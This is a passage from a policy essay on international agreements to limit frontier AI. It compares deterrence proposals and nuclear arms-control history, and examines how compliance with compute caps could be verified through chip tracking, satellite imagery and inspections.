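MAIM relies on a vulnerability that already exists and that each state has a motive to escape. Plan A makes that vulnerability a term of the deal, much as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences kept both superpowers exposed. A strike under Plan A would also respond to a breach of published rules, whereas a strike under MAIM would rest on a guess about how close the rival was to dominance. In the example, the striker also loses its own data centres under Plan A, which raises its total loss from 20 to 60. The threshold for attacking therefore becomes 60%, and a vague warning of 5% to 50% no longer justifies a strike.

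The high threshold for striking also helps a cheater, who may count on the other side not to strike when it sees only an even chance of a violation. Plan A therefore needs good monitoring more than MAIM does. If inspectors could bring the estimated chance of a violation to something like 5% or 90% in most cases, the high threshold would prevent mistaken strikes without protecting violators.

Losing data centres would also be far less terrible than losing cities. This makes the threat easier to believe than the one Kissinger criticised, but a government that expected permanent dominance might accept the loss. The scheme works only if it covers nearly all the compute that matters, because a hidden project would survive the exchange and could use everything that Plan A's open research had published. According to the critique, Plan A describes visibility and the stalemate in detail but has no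 procedures for making decisions. Mutual vulnerability can make two governments reluctant to break a rule, but they would still need a way to decide what the rule should be next year, when the technology has changed.

### Deterrence inside an agreement

Deterrence could help most by adding a penalty that, unlike a cut-off of chips, either country could impose on the other. Each could respond to a violation if the other's largest data centres were vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to allow inspections, because a country that isn't racing would want to prove it.

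Even with deterrence, an agreement would need inspectors to reduce uncertainty about each country's AI programme, and a hotline to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Deterrence also doesn't settle who gains from a freeze. A threat to destroy Chinese data centres might stop China from overtaking the United States, but it wouldn't make China more willing to stay behind. China would then have a strong reason to look for compute that the United States couldn't attack.

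Deterrence is also of little use against people who have no data centres to attack. A government can threaten a rival state over the models it trains, but it can't credibly threaten everyone who has downloaded one. Fearon expects AI's most worrying effects on national security to come from individuals and small groups that gain access to biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction. With billions of people in the world, he thinks someone would use a deadly pathogen if everyone could make one.

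## Nuclear arms control as a model

After 1945, governments relied on deterrence, but they also tried to place nuclear technology under international ownership, stop more states from getting the bomb, and cap the arsenals of the two largest nuclear powers. The attempt at international ownership failed almost at once. The ban on new nuclear states has lasted more than half a century, but the last cap on American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Proposals for AI borrow from all of these approaches, so "arms control for AI" can mean very different agreements.

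### International ownership

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several study the 1940s, when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have looked naive. In 1946 the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. That June the financier Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations. He added terms that barred any state from using a veto to protect a violator from punishment and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

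The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy atomic bombs before settling the controls. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz covers, think Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty.

The order of the steps was a serious obstacle in itself. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb programme while the United States was still armed. Even if the United States had then disarmed honestly, its engineers would still have known how to build a bomb, so it would have been far ahead if the plan had collapsed. Fearon describes this kind of commitment problem. The Soviet Union continued its programme and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

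A freeze on frontier AI would have a similar flaw, because American companies would restart with more chips and stronger models if it broke down. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

Some researchers still want international ownership. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also covered in the review, revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea for new technologies, and others would eventually move frontier development into one global project. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a project could become powerful compared with any of its member states, which makes it an odd choice for governments. If the limits on everyone else lasted until a particular country joined, that country could also keep them in force by staying out.

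### The non-proliferation bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required less of the great powers. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised not to help anyone else get them. All other members renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

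The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. Its powers grew slowly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments did not agree on a model for full inspections until the early 1970s.

Neither superpower wanted more states to have nuclear weapons, so their interests aligned on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread. For many other states, joining was close to an assurance game, because each was safer without the bomb if its neighbours also went without.

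The NPT has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed the decision, and left in 2003, although the United States and others do not recognise its departure. The disarmament promise has been the weakest part of the bargain. Finke notes that 95 states have signed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of them has any.

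### An agency and a chip treaty for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) adapts this arrangement to frontier AI. Governments would first require their own companies to report large training runs, assess the risks beforehand and submit to independent tests. An International AI Agency would then turn the national rules into common standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, help members share in the benefits. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the national AI safety institutes and the regular AI summits, and treats inspections of data centres as a distant goal.

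A Secure Chips Agreement would give states an incentive to comply. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed the agency's standards, much as the NPT allows nuclear exports only to states that accept IAEA safeguards. Members would also register each chip and track who held it. Later chips might report their location, or stop working without regular authorisation.

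AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. According to Belfield, each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. States also can't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because developers need each new generation to stay competitive. Controls could leave nearly everyone unaffected, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

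The main difference from the NPT is who the suppliers would be. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped write the NPT and had reasons to enforce it. Belfield expects the AI agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. The Secure Chips Agreement would then be a more elaborate version of American export controls. Belfield replies that the controls of 2024 cut China off from advanced chips, whereas the agreement would let it regain access by accepting safeguards. That would be a better offer, but China would still be accepting rules it had no part in writing, and the leading states would promise nothing comparable to disarmament.

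Belfield also proposes that a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies conduct frontier training runs at highly secure sites. This might be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or country. But it offers China less than Baruch offered the Soviet Union, which would have been a member of the international authority.

All these steps build on national rules that Belfield believed were already taking shape. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had required American companies to report their largest training runs. His administration has also rejected centralised international control of AI, so the first two steps now lack the support of the United States, whose chips the other steps would rely on.

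### Limits between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union began their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. The main agreements that followed differed in what they limited and how they ended.

| Agreement | Main limit | Duration and notice to withdraw | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Unlimited; six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
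| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Five years; six months | Expired in 1977 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Unlimited; six months | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | 15 years; six months | Expired in 2009 |
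| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Ten years, plus up to five; three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could see them. It did not limit warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted several to each missile, and their warhead totals kept rising. A limit on training compute has a similar weakness, since better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute.

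Timing also matters for AI. The Soviet Union refused international control in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and accepted limits in 1972, after it roughly caught up in long-range missiles. New START expired with no successor. Its limits had lost much of their force three years earlier, when Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty.

### Did China accept nuclear reduction talks?

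President Trump has long wanted China to join the next agreement. On 20 November 2026 he said that China had agreed for the first time to negotiate on reducing nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Türkiye's *ABD Başkanı Trump* (2026). He had met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen the day before.

The three leaders' declaration does not support the claim. It promises a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" (Tang, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, 2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry's version promises the same (EconoTimes, *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue*, 2026). Governments can reduce nuclear risks with hotlines or launch notifications without giving up any warheads. The leaders announced no plans for arms-control talks and set no timetable (Reuters,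 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). On the flight home, Trump said that an agreement on limits would be very hard to negotiate (Reuters, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*).

China has also held official talks about nuclear arms before. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* describes brief talks with the United States that later stalled. Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*, which summarises an American analysis of the summit, reports that these talks took place in 2023 and that China suspended them in 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. China had already endorsed the declaration's best-known sentence, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear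 war and avoiding arms races* (2022). According to Lebanon24, China will now discuss nuclear risks in a three-way format with the United States and Russia for the first time.

China usually responds to requests for limits by saying that the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first. Reuters cites estimates of about 410 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones in 2023, and 5,420 Russian ones in March 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A ceiling at present levels would therefore keep China a distant third. China may be more willing to accept limits on AI, where it trails by months, unless it thinks a lead of a few months could become permanent.

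### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that combines mutual limits on rivals with non-proliferation (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Under it, the United States and China would stop training frontier AI models and press everyone else to do the same. The researchers think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably be catastrophic, and that making it safe could take decades.

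Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 21 times the higher limit to train. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site to approve any training run above 10²² operations. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Companies could still use existing models and develop specialised ones, such as models for medical diagnosis.

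The draft also bans or monitors research that would make general AI more capable, training cheaper or the treaty harder to verify. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. But a ban on both countries' research would go much further than that law, which protected an American lead and let the government continue its own research.

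An Executive Council, at first with only the United States and China as members, would decide by consensus. A technical body would track chips and update the limits. Either country could veto its decisions, though the head of the body could make urgent changes for 30 days. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does with the IAEA.

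MIRI's draft treaty would be enforced much more harshly than the American and Russian treaties, whose parties could complain, suspend their participation or leave. Members with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could respond with sanctions, then cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes on its facilities. However, if the Council decides by consensus, a formal finding against the United States or China would presumably need that country's own vote. Baruch's plan would have removed this veto, and the Soviet Union opposed the plan partly for that reason. The United States and China could jointly enforce MIRI's treaty against everyone else, but they would have to rely on threats to enforce it against each other.

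MIRI's *Summary* proposes reaching the full agreement gradually. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. After testing inspection methods together, they would negotiate binding limits and invite other countries to join.

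MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for the full treaty does not exist. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. In the earlier worked example, a 10% risk of catastrophe lowered the confidence a state needs in its rival to 34%, but only if its government believed the estimate. According to Scher and colleagues, the draft would also give up the American lead in AI, although the United States would keep the strongest existing models, as it would under any freeze.

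### How would the limits end?

A treaty that stops useful research needs a way to decide when the research can resume. Finke examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none defined when the danger would be over. The agreements instead specify how long they last, how a party may leave, or both.

Finke considers several tests for when to relax a limit on compute. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race. An expert council could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not accept its verdict. A long period without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because it would not show what less restricted development might produce. Using that test would also give anyone who wanted to keep the limits a reason to stage an accident.

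Finke recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover AI outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. This notice would give the remaining members time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

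MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and obliges the departing state to cooperate while the others make sure it cannot build superintelligence. A great power determined to leave would probably refuse to cooperate. Finke's agreement would be easier to accept, and Fearon's model also suggests that governments settle short deals faster than permanent ones. But a country that wanted to resume the race would only have to reject every proposed condition for five years.

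### Is AI too different?

Many critics think the nuclear comparison fails because AI is a technology with uses throughout the economy rather than a weapon. A state that renounced nuclear weapons could still build nuclear power stations, but a state that stops developing frontier AI gives up civilian benefits as well as avoiding the danger. This objection is the hardest to answer because it concerns what states would lose by holding back. MIRI's exceptions for existing and specialised systems would reduce that loss, but governments also expect large gains from better general-purpose models.

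Governments built the first nuclear bombs, but companies build frontier AI, and inspections might expose their trade secrets. Belfield writes that this concern led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the biological weapons treaty in the 1990s. But inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty regularly visit commercial plants, so private ownership does not rule out inspection.

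Copying is a greater problem for non-proliferation. Sastry and colleagues, who compare compute to uranium in detail, accept that nuclear history has no direct equivalent to a developer releasing a model's weights. Belfield answers that although the finished model may be intangible, training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy, so governments should apply controls before and during training. This could work for future models, but not for those already released.

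Critics also say that AI has no clear line between civilian and military use. Defenders of the comparison can reply that the nuclear lines did not simply follow from physics either. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the usual 20% boundary between low and high enrichment is largely a convention. In 1972 negotiators defined an intercontinental missile by the shortest distance between the north-eastern edge of the continental United States and the north-western edge of the Soviet Union. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Negotiators chose these lines because both sides could accept and apply them, even where they only roughly matched the danger.

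These examples show that a somewhat arbitrary line can work, but not that an AI line would last. Uranium enriched to 20% is no closer to being a bomb now than it was in 1970, but a training run of 10²⁴ operations produces a more capable model every year. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to redraw its lines often, and each revision would reopen the bargaining over who gains. Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, draws on the INF Treaty to suggest making permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart.

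### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz argues that much of this criticism misunderstands the comparison's purpose. Researchers often take concepts such as deterrence and stability from nuclear history, which help them describe competition over AI more precisely, including where it differs from the Cold War. They also draw warnings from that history. Ord, for example, shows that Soviet spies obtained the main ideas of the Manhattan Project despite tight security at Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the belief that they can keep their methods secret until the last moment.

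Other researchers cite the plans of the 1940s to show that governments have considered radical proposals before and may do so again after a shock. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble a nuclear bomb. Hatz adds that a failed comparison can be informative, because it can help explain why an IAEA for AI would struggle.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to the treaty proposals. Hatz reviewed only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations for AI, so the sample probably favours people who find the comparison useful. Belfield and MIRI also adapt particular nuclear institutions and treaty articles, not just concepts, so the objections about copying and moving lines still apply to their proposals. The case for borrowing this directly is strongest for physical equipment. In a study of nuclear verification, Baker concludes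 that the problems of verifying AI agreements may be manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods and institutions in advance.

### Agreements between enemies

Rivals have reached arms agreements at times of great hostility. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in May 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The US Senate never approved SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree at Reykjavik that year because of American plans for missile defence. They signed the INF Treaty the following year. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

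These agreements made the arsenals more predictable and later helped to shrink them, but they did not end the proxy wars or stop either side from modernising its weapons. The American stockpile fell from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700 in 2023, but most of the reduction came after 1989, as the rivalry was fading. The NPT's success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons depended less on good relations between the two sides. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although many more have the industry to build them.

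The two sides also cooperated on nuclear safety while they were aiming missiles at each other. In a study that Hatz covers, Ding compared American attempts to share safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. More complex technologies required more technical cooperation and trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. If AI is similar, the United States and China could share simple safeguards well before either would let the other examine its best model.

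## How compliance could be checked

A limit on AI would reassure neither government unless each could check that the other was complying. Nuclear inspectors have been making such checks for more than 50 years, and their job is easier because nuclear treaties limit things they can count.

### What nuclear inspectors count

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how governments have checked three kinds of agreement. For agreements meant to stop new states from getting nuclear weapons, the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. Each state reports how much it has and where, and inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They leave cameras and tamper-evident seals so that they don't have to recount everything on the next visit.

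The IAEA aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, it aims for at least a 90% chance of detection. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Critics say that a bomb needs less material and that modern centrifuges work too fast for these inspection intervals.

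The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance by counting finished weapons. The SALT I agreements relied on satellites, because Moscow refused inspections for fear of spying. From the INF Treaty onwards, each side told the other where its missiles were and accepted a fixed number of visits a year to declared sites. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. A network of about 300 stations monitors compliance with bans on nuclear tests by measuring shock waves and sampling the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six North Korean tests.

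Baker finds that the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, though weaker ones have failed. The IAEA's original inspections concentrated on sites that states had declared, and in 1991, after the Gulf War, governments learned that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Inspectors also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Many states now let the IAEA investigate almost any location, but it still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. The stronger systems' record is weaker evidence that they work than it seems, because few states are known to have tried to cheat them.

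### Would AI be any harder?

Baker considered a narrow case, rules on training large models in data centres. Inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log of each chip's activity that the chip's owner could not secretly alter. In nuclear negotiations, governments had objected mainly to the risk to secrets and security, the cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers. Baker asked whether these objections would be more serious for AI inspections.

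He concluded that, with preparation, each of these problems would be no worse than one states had already managed. Companies may not want foreign inspectors near their data centres, for example, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, and other states accepted IAEA cameras close to secret centrifuge designs. By his rough calculation, direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards.

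The first preparation is for engineers to develop secure and affordable ways to check a chip without exposing the models and data on it. The second is to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that governments can extend when they have the political will. The IAEA began with research reactors, and Washington and Moscow tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before they applied them to long-range ones. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, changes that the IAEA could make by majority vote came years sooner than those that each state had to ratify.

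Baker did the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He makes a good case that the political objections to AI inspections are familiar, but he relies on separate research, then still under way, to show that inspections are technically feasible. Chips also don't leave radioactive particles for inspectors to find after they are gone, as uranium can.

### What AI inspectors could count

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say inspectors would have to make sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, that new chips go to monitored sites, and that no large groups of existing chips stay hidden. They think the first two tasks are technically feasible for now. So few companies make advanced chips and their components that inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. There they could count the chips, measure power use and network traffic, and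 rerun parts of a declared training job to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Using public sources, Epoch AI located large data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a more thorough search would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

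Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers that look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips may need only the kind of chiller that hospitals and hotels have, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the test included only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better than this, but owners who try to hide their data centres may be able to conceal larger ones.

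### The arithmetic of a training cap

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on how long it would take to break the agreement. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. In theory an H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but training never keeps chips fully busy, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable working figure. The number of chip-days needed to reach the cap is then

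10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29,000

Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the cap, and 1,000 chips would take about 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten also compare proposals that set the cap at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a cluster would take to reach each cap, assuming that training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips.

| H100 chips | Approximate power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
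|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Governments can set the size at which owners must declare a chip cluster by deciding how long a secret violation should take. If they want it to take at least a year, owners must declare any cluster of about 80 chips or more. MIRI's draft sets the threshold at 16 chips, so a violation would take five years.

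A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs is too low to enforce by satellite. Satellites reliably detect only sites that could exceed it within about three days, and a site that would need a month could be mistaken for a hospital. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, chip tracking and informers instead. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce by satellite, because even 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years to reach it, but it would also permit training runs that use almost 50 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

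The same calculation determines how often inspectors must visit. The IAEA can wait a month or more between visits because making a bomb from diverted material also takes time. At a site with 10,000 chips, a developer could start and finish a forbidden training run in the four days between two inspections, so large sites would need continuous monitoring.

Sixteen chips are also enough for smaller violations. An undeclared 16-chip cluster could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²² operations for unapproved runs in 18 days, and its limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model in six months. Ten such clusters linked over the internet could complete a full training run of 10²⁴ operations in six months, if the developer could make training work over slow connections. Scher and colleagues would count linked chips as a single cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover the link.

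A fixed cap becomes less effective as training methods become more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take an eighth as many, and 16 chips could train it in about seven and a half months. To restore the five-year delay, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to two, and inspectors would have to register individual workstations. A halving every year is not an extreme assumption, since DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored GPT-4 less than three years later with a fifth of the compute. If governments controlled all new chips, however, the owner of a hidden cluster could not replace old ones, so the cluster would lose computing power as training methods improved.

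### Inspections that reveal too much

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, and they could have used those visits to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the defence publication War on the Rocks, uses this episode to introduce an argument that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made in 2020.

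Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival is doing the same, but the access that reveals cheating can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Sometimes no level of access is enough to verify an agreement without endangering the country being inspected. The problem is worst when satellites aren't enough and inspectors must enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

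As Daley points out, AI data centres are such places. The same chips may serve customers, train new models and analyse intelligence. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how a company organises its most valuable work and which sites the military uses. A rival could steal the methods or add the sites to its target list. The locations of the largest data centres are largely known, so the greater danger is that a rival learns which ones matter most. START I let each side suspend most inspections in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces, but a state could not disperse its data centres in the same way.

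Daley argues that in AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. If a government fears that inspectors will learn too much, it gives them less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home and abroad can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the government's original fear. Better analysis can keep this cycle going, because software that finds a forbidden run in limited data can also infer how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A government must also consider what its rival could learn from today's records with better AI in a few years.

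This is a plausible account of how negotiations could fail, although Daley doesn't measure any of the effects. The nuclear powers faced similar pressures and still progressed from monitoring by satellite to counting warheads by hand, partly because a soft cover let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. Daley calls this property "filterability". An agreement on AI would need a similar way to show inspectors what they need to know without revealing the rest.

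### How ready are the technical answers?

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months. Each could provide evidence independently of the others.

Security features inside chips could record what the chips do, so that inspectors could compare the record with what the owner declared. This method would reveal the most, but each side would have to trust the other's chip designers. China would be relying on records from American chips, and the United States on records from Huawei chips. Many existing chips might also need replacing.

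Devices attached from outside could avoid some of these problems. One kind would copy the data passing between chips, and another would measure power use to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. Both sides could examine the devices before installing them, and a small computer cluster that both trusted could analyse the results without showing either side the underlying models.

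The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation talks or makes a mistake. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to deal with every problem they identified in the technical methods. They also warned that a cheat could probably get round these methods until researchers made substantial progress, because nobody had yet built or properly tested many of them.

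Research had advanced by 2026, but the gap remained. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but they would need another method to decide whether a declared job was allowed. The proposal does not address undeclared chips. Daley reports that other researchers have measured and reduced the information that leaks in six limited verification tasks. He considers it conjecture that such methods would protect secrets from a hostile state.

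Baker's first preparation from 2023 is therefore still incomplete. Daley suggests that the two countries start jointly testing what each method detects and what information it leaks before they negotiate a treaty. The scientists who developed the methods for monitoring nuclear tests spent two decades on similar work, and AI negotiators won't have that long.

### How much access states have granted

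Even good technology helps only if governments let inspectors use it. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the inspection provisions of 31 arms control agreements from an Uppsala University database on a scale from 0 to 100. They combined six features:

- the number of ways to check compliance
- how much inspectors may see
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
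- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them
- provisions for satellites and other national surveillance
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

START I scored highest with 59 points, followed by New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons averaged 14 points more than the others, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics matters more than how dangerous the weapons are, and that the superpowers accepted thorough inspections because both had the motive and the ability to demand them.

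The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well. Iran was much weaker than the other parties, and it accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from economic sanctions. Offering China access to chips in return for inspections would be a similar trade.

The scores come from a two-day research event in April 2026. The researchers gave the most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access. Other weights would change the ranking, as users can see in the online tool. The researchers scored each agreement's provisions, not how well it caught cheating. None of the six features measures political conditions, so their main conclusion is an interpretation of the exceptions.

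Inspections can also stop despite a high score. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and that the United States later revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could fully confirm that the other did. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied.

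Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events sooner than deep access to AI models or training data. This fits Baker's advice to start with a limited system. Even strong inspection powers may go unused. Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a short-notice inspection of another member, which has no right to refuse, but no state has ever demanded one.

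### Research ideas and existing models

Large training runs are the easiest AI activity to check because they need many chips, a lot of power and weeks of work. Research into more efficient training methods may need little of any of these. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have developed about half of the new methods in two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100 chips. The experiments for such a method took about 10²¹ operations or less, which eight of these chips can perform in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

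Researchers need more compute to confirm that an idea works at full scale, and many ideas fail at that point. Inspectors might therefore miss the invention of a new method but notice its first large test. They could also watch the people involved. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, and he lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors based inside companies, AI systems that review code, and sting operations. Some of these measures have precedents. For example, the US government has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

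But much of the list is closer to police work or counterintelligence than to counting missiles, and would be hard to use in a country whose government was running the secret project. It would also become less effective as AI systems, which are easier to copy and hide than people, took over more of the research. The open research in AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would leave inspectors with fewer secrets to expose, though cheats could use that research too.

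Checking how people use existing models is harder still. Anyone can run an open-weight model on chips that fall below every proposed limit, and there is no training run for inspectors to detect. Daley notes that even where a treaty caps training, developers can get new capabilities from a finished reasoning model by giving it more computing time on each problem. Some of Scher's measures would monitor what users ask AI systems to do, or stop chips from running unapproved models, but they apply only to declared chips. If two governments promised not to use AI to write malware or design pathogens, each would have to rely mostly on spies and evidence left by attacks to check the other's compliance.

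## Engineered pathogens and loss of control

Inspectors could rarely catch a government that used AI to design a pathogen, so whether governments kept a promise not to do so would depend mostly on whether they wanted to. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, thinks they would want to. He has campaigned about the dangers of AI since leaving Google in 2023, and he sorts those dangers by whether governments' interests coincide.

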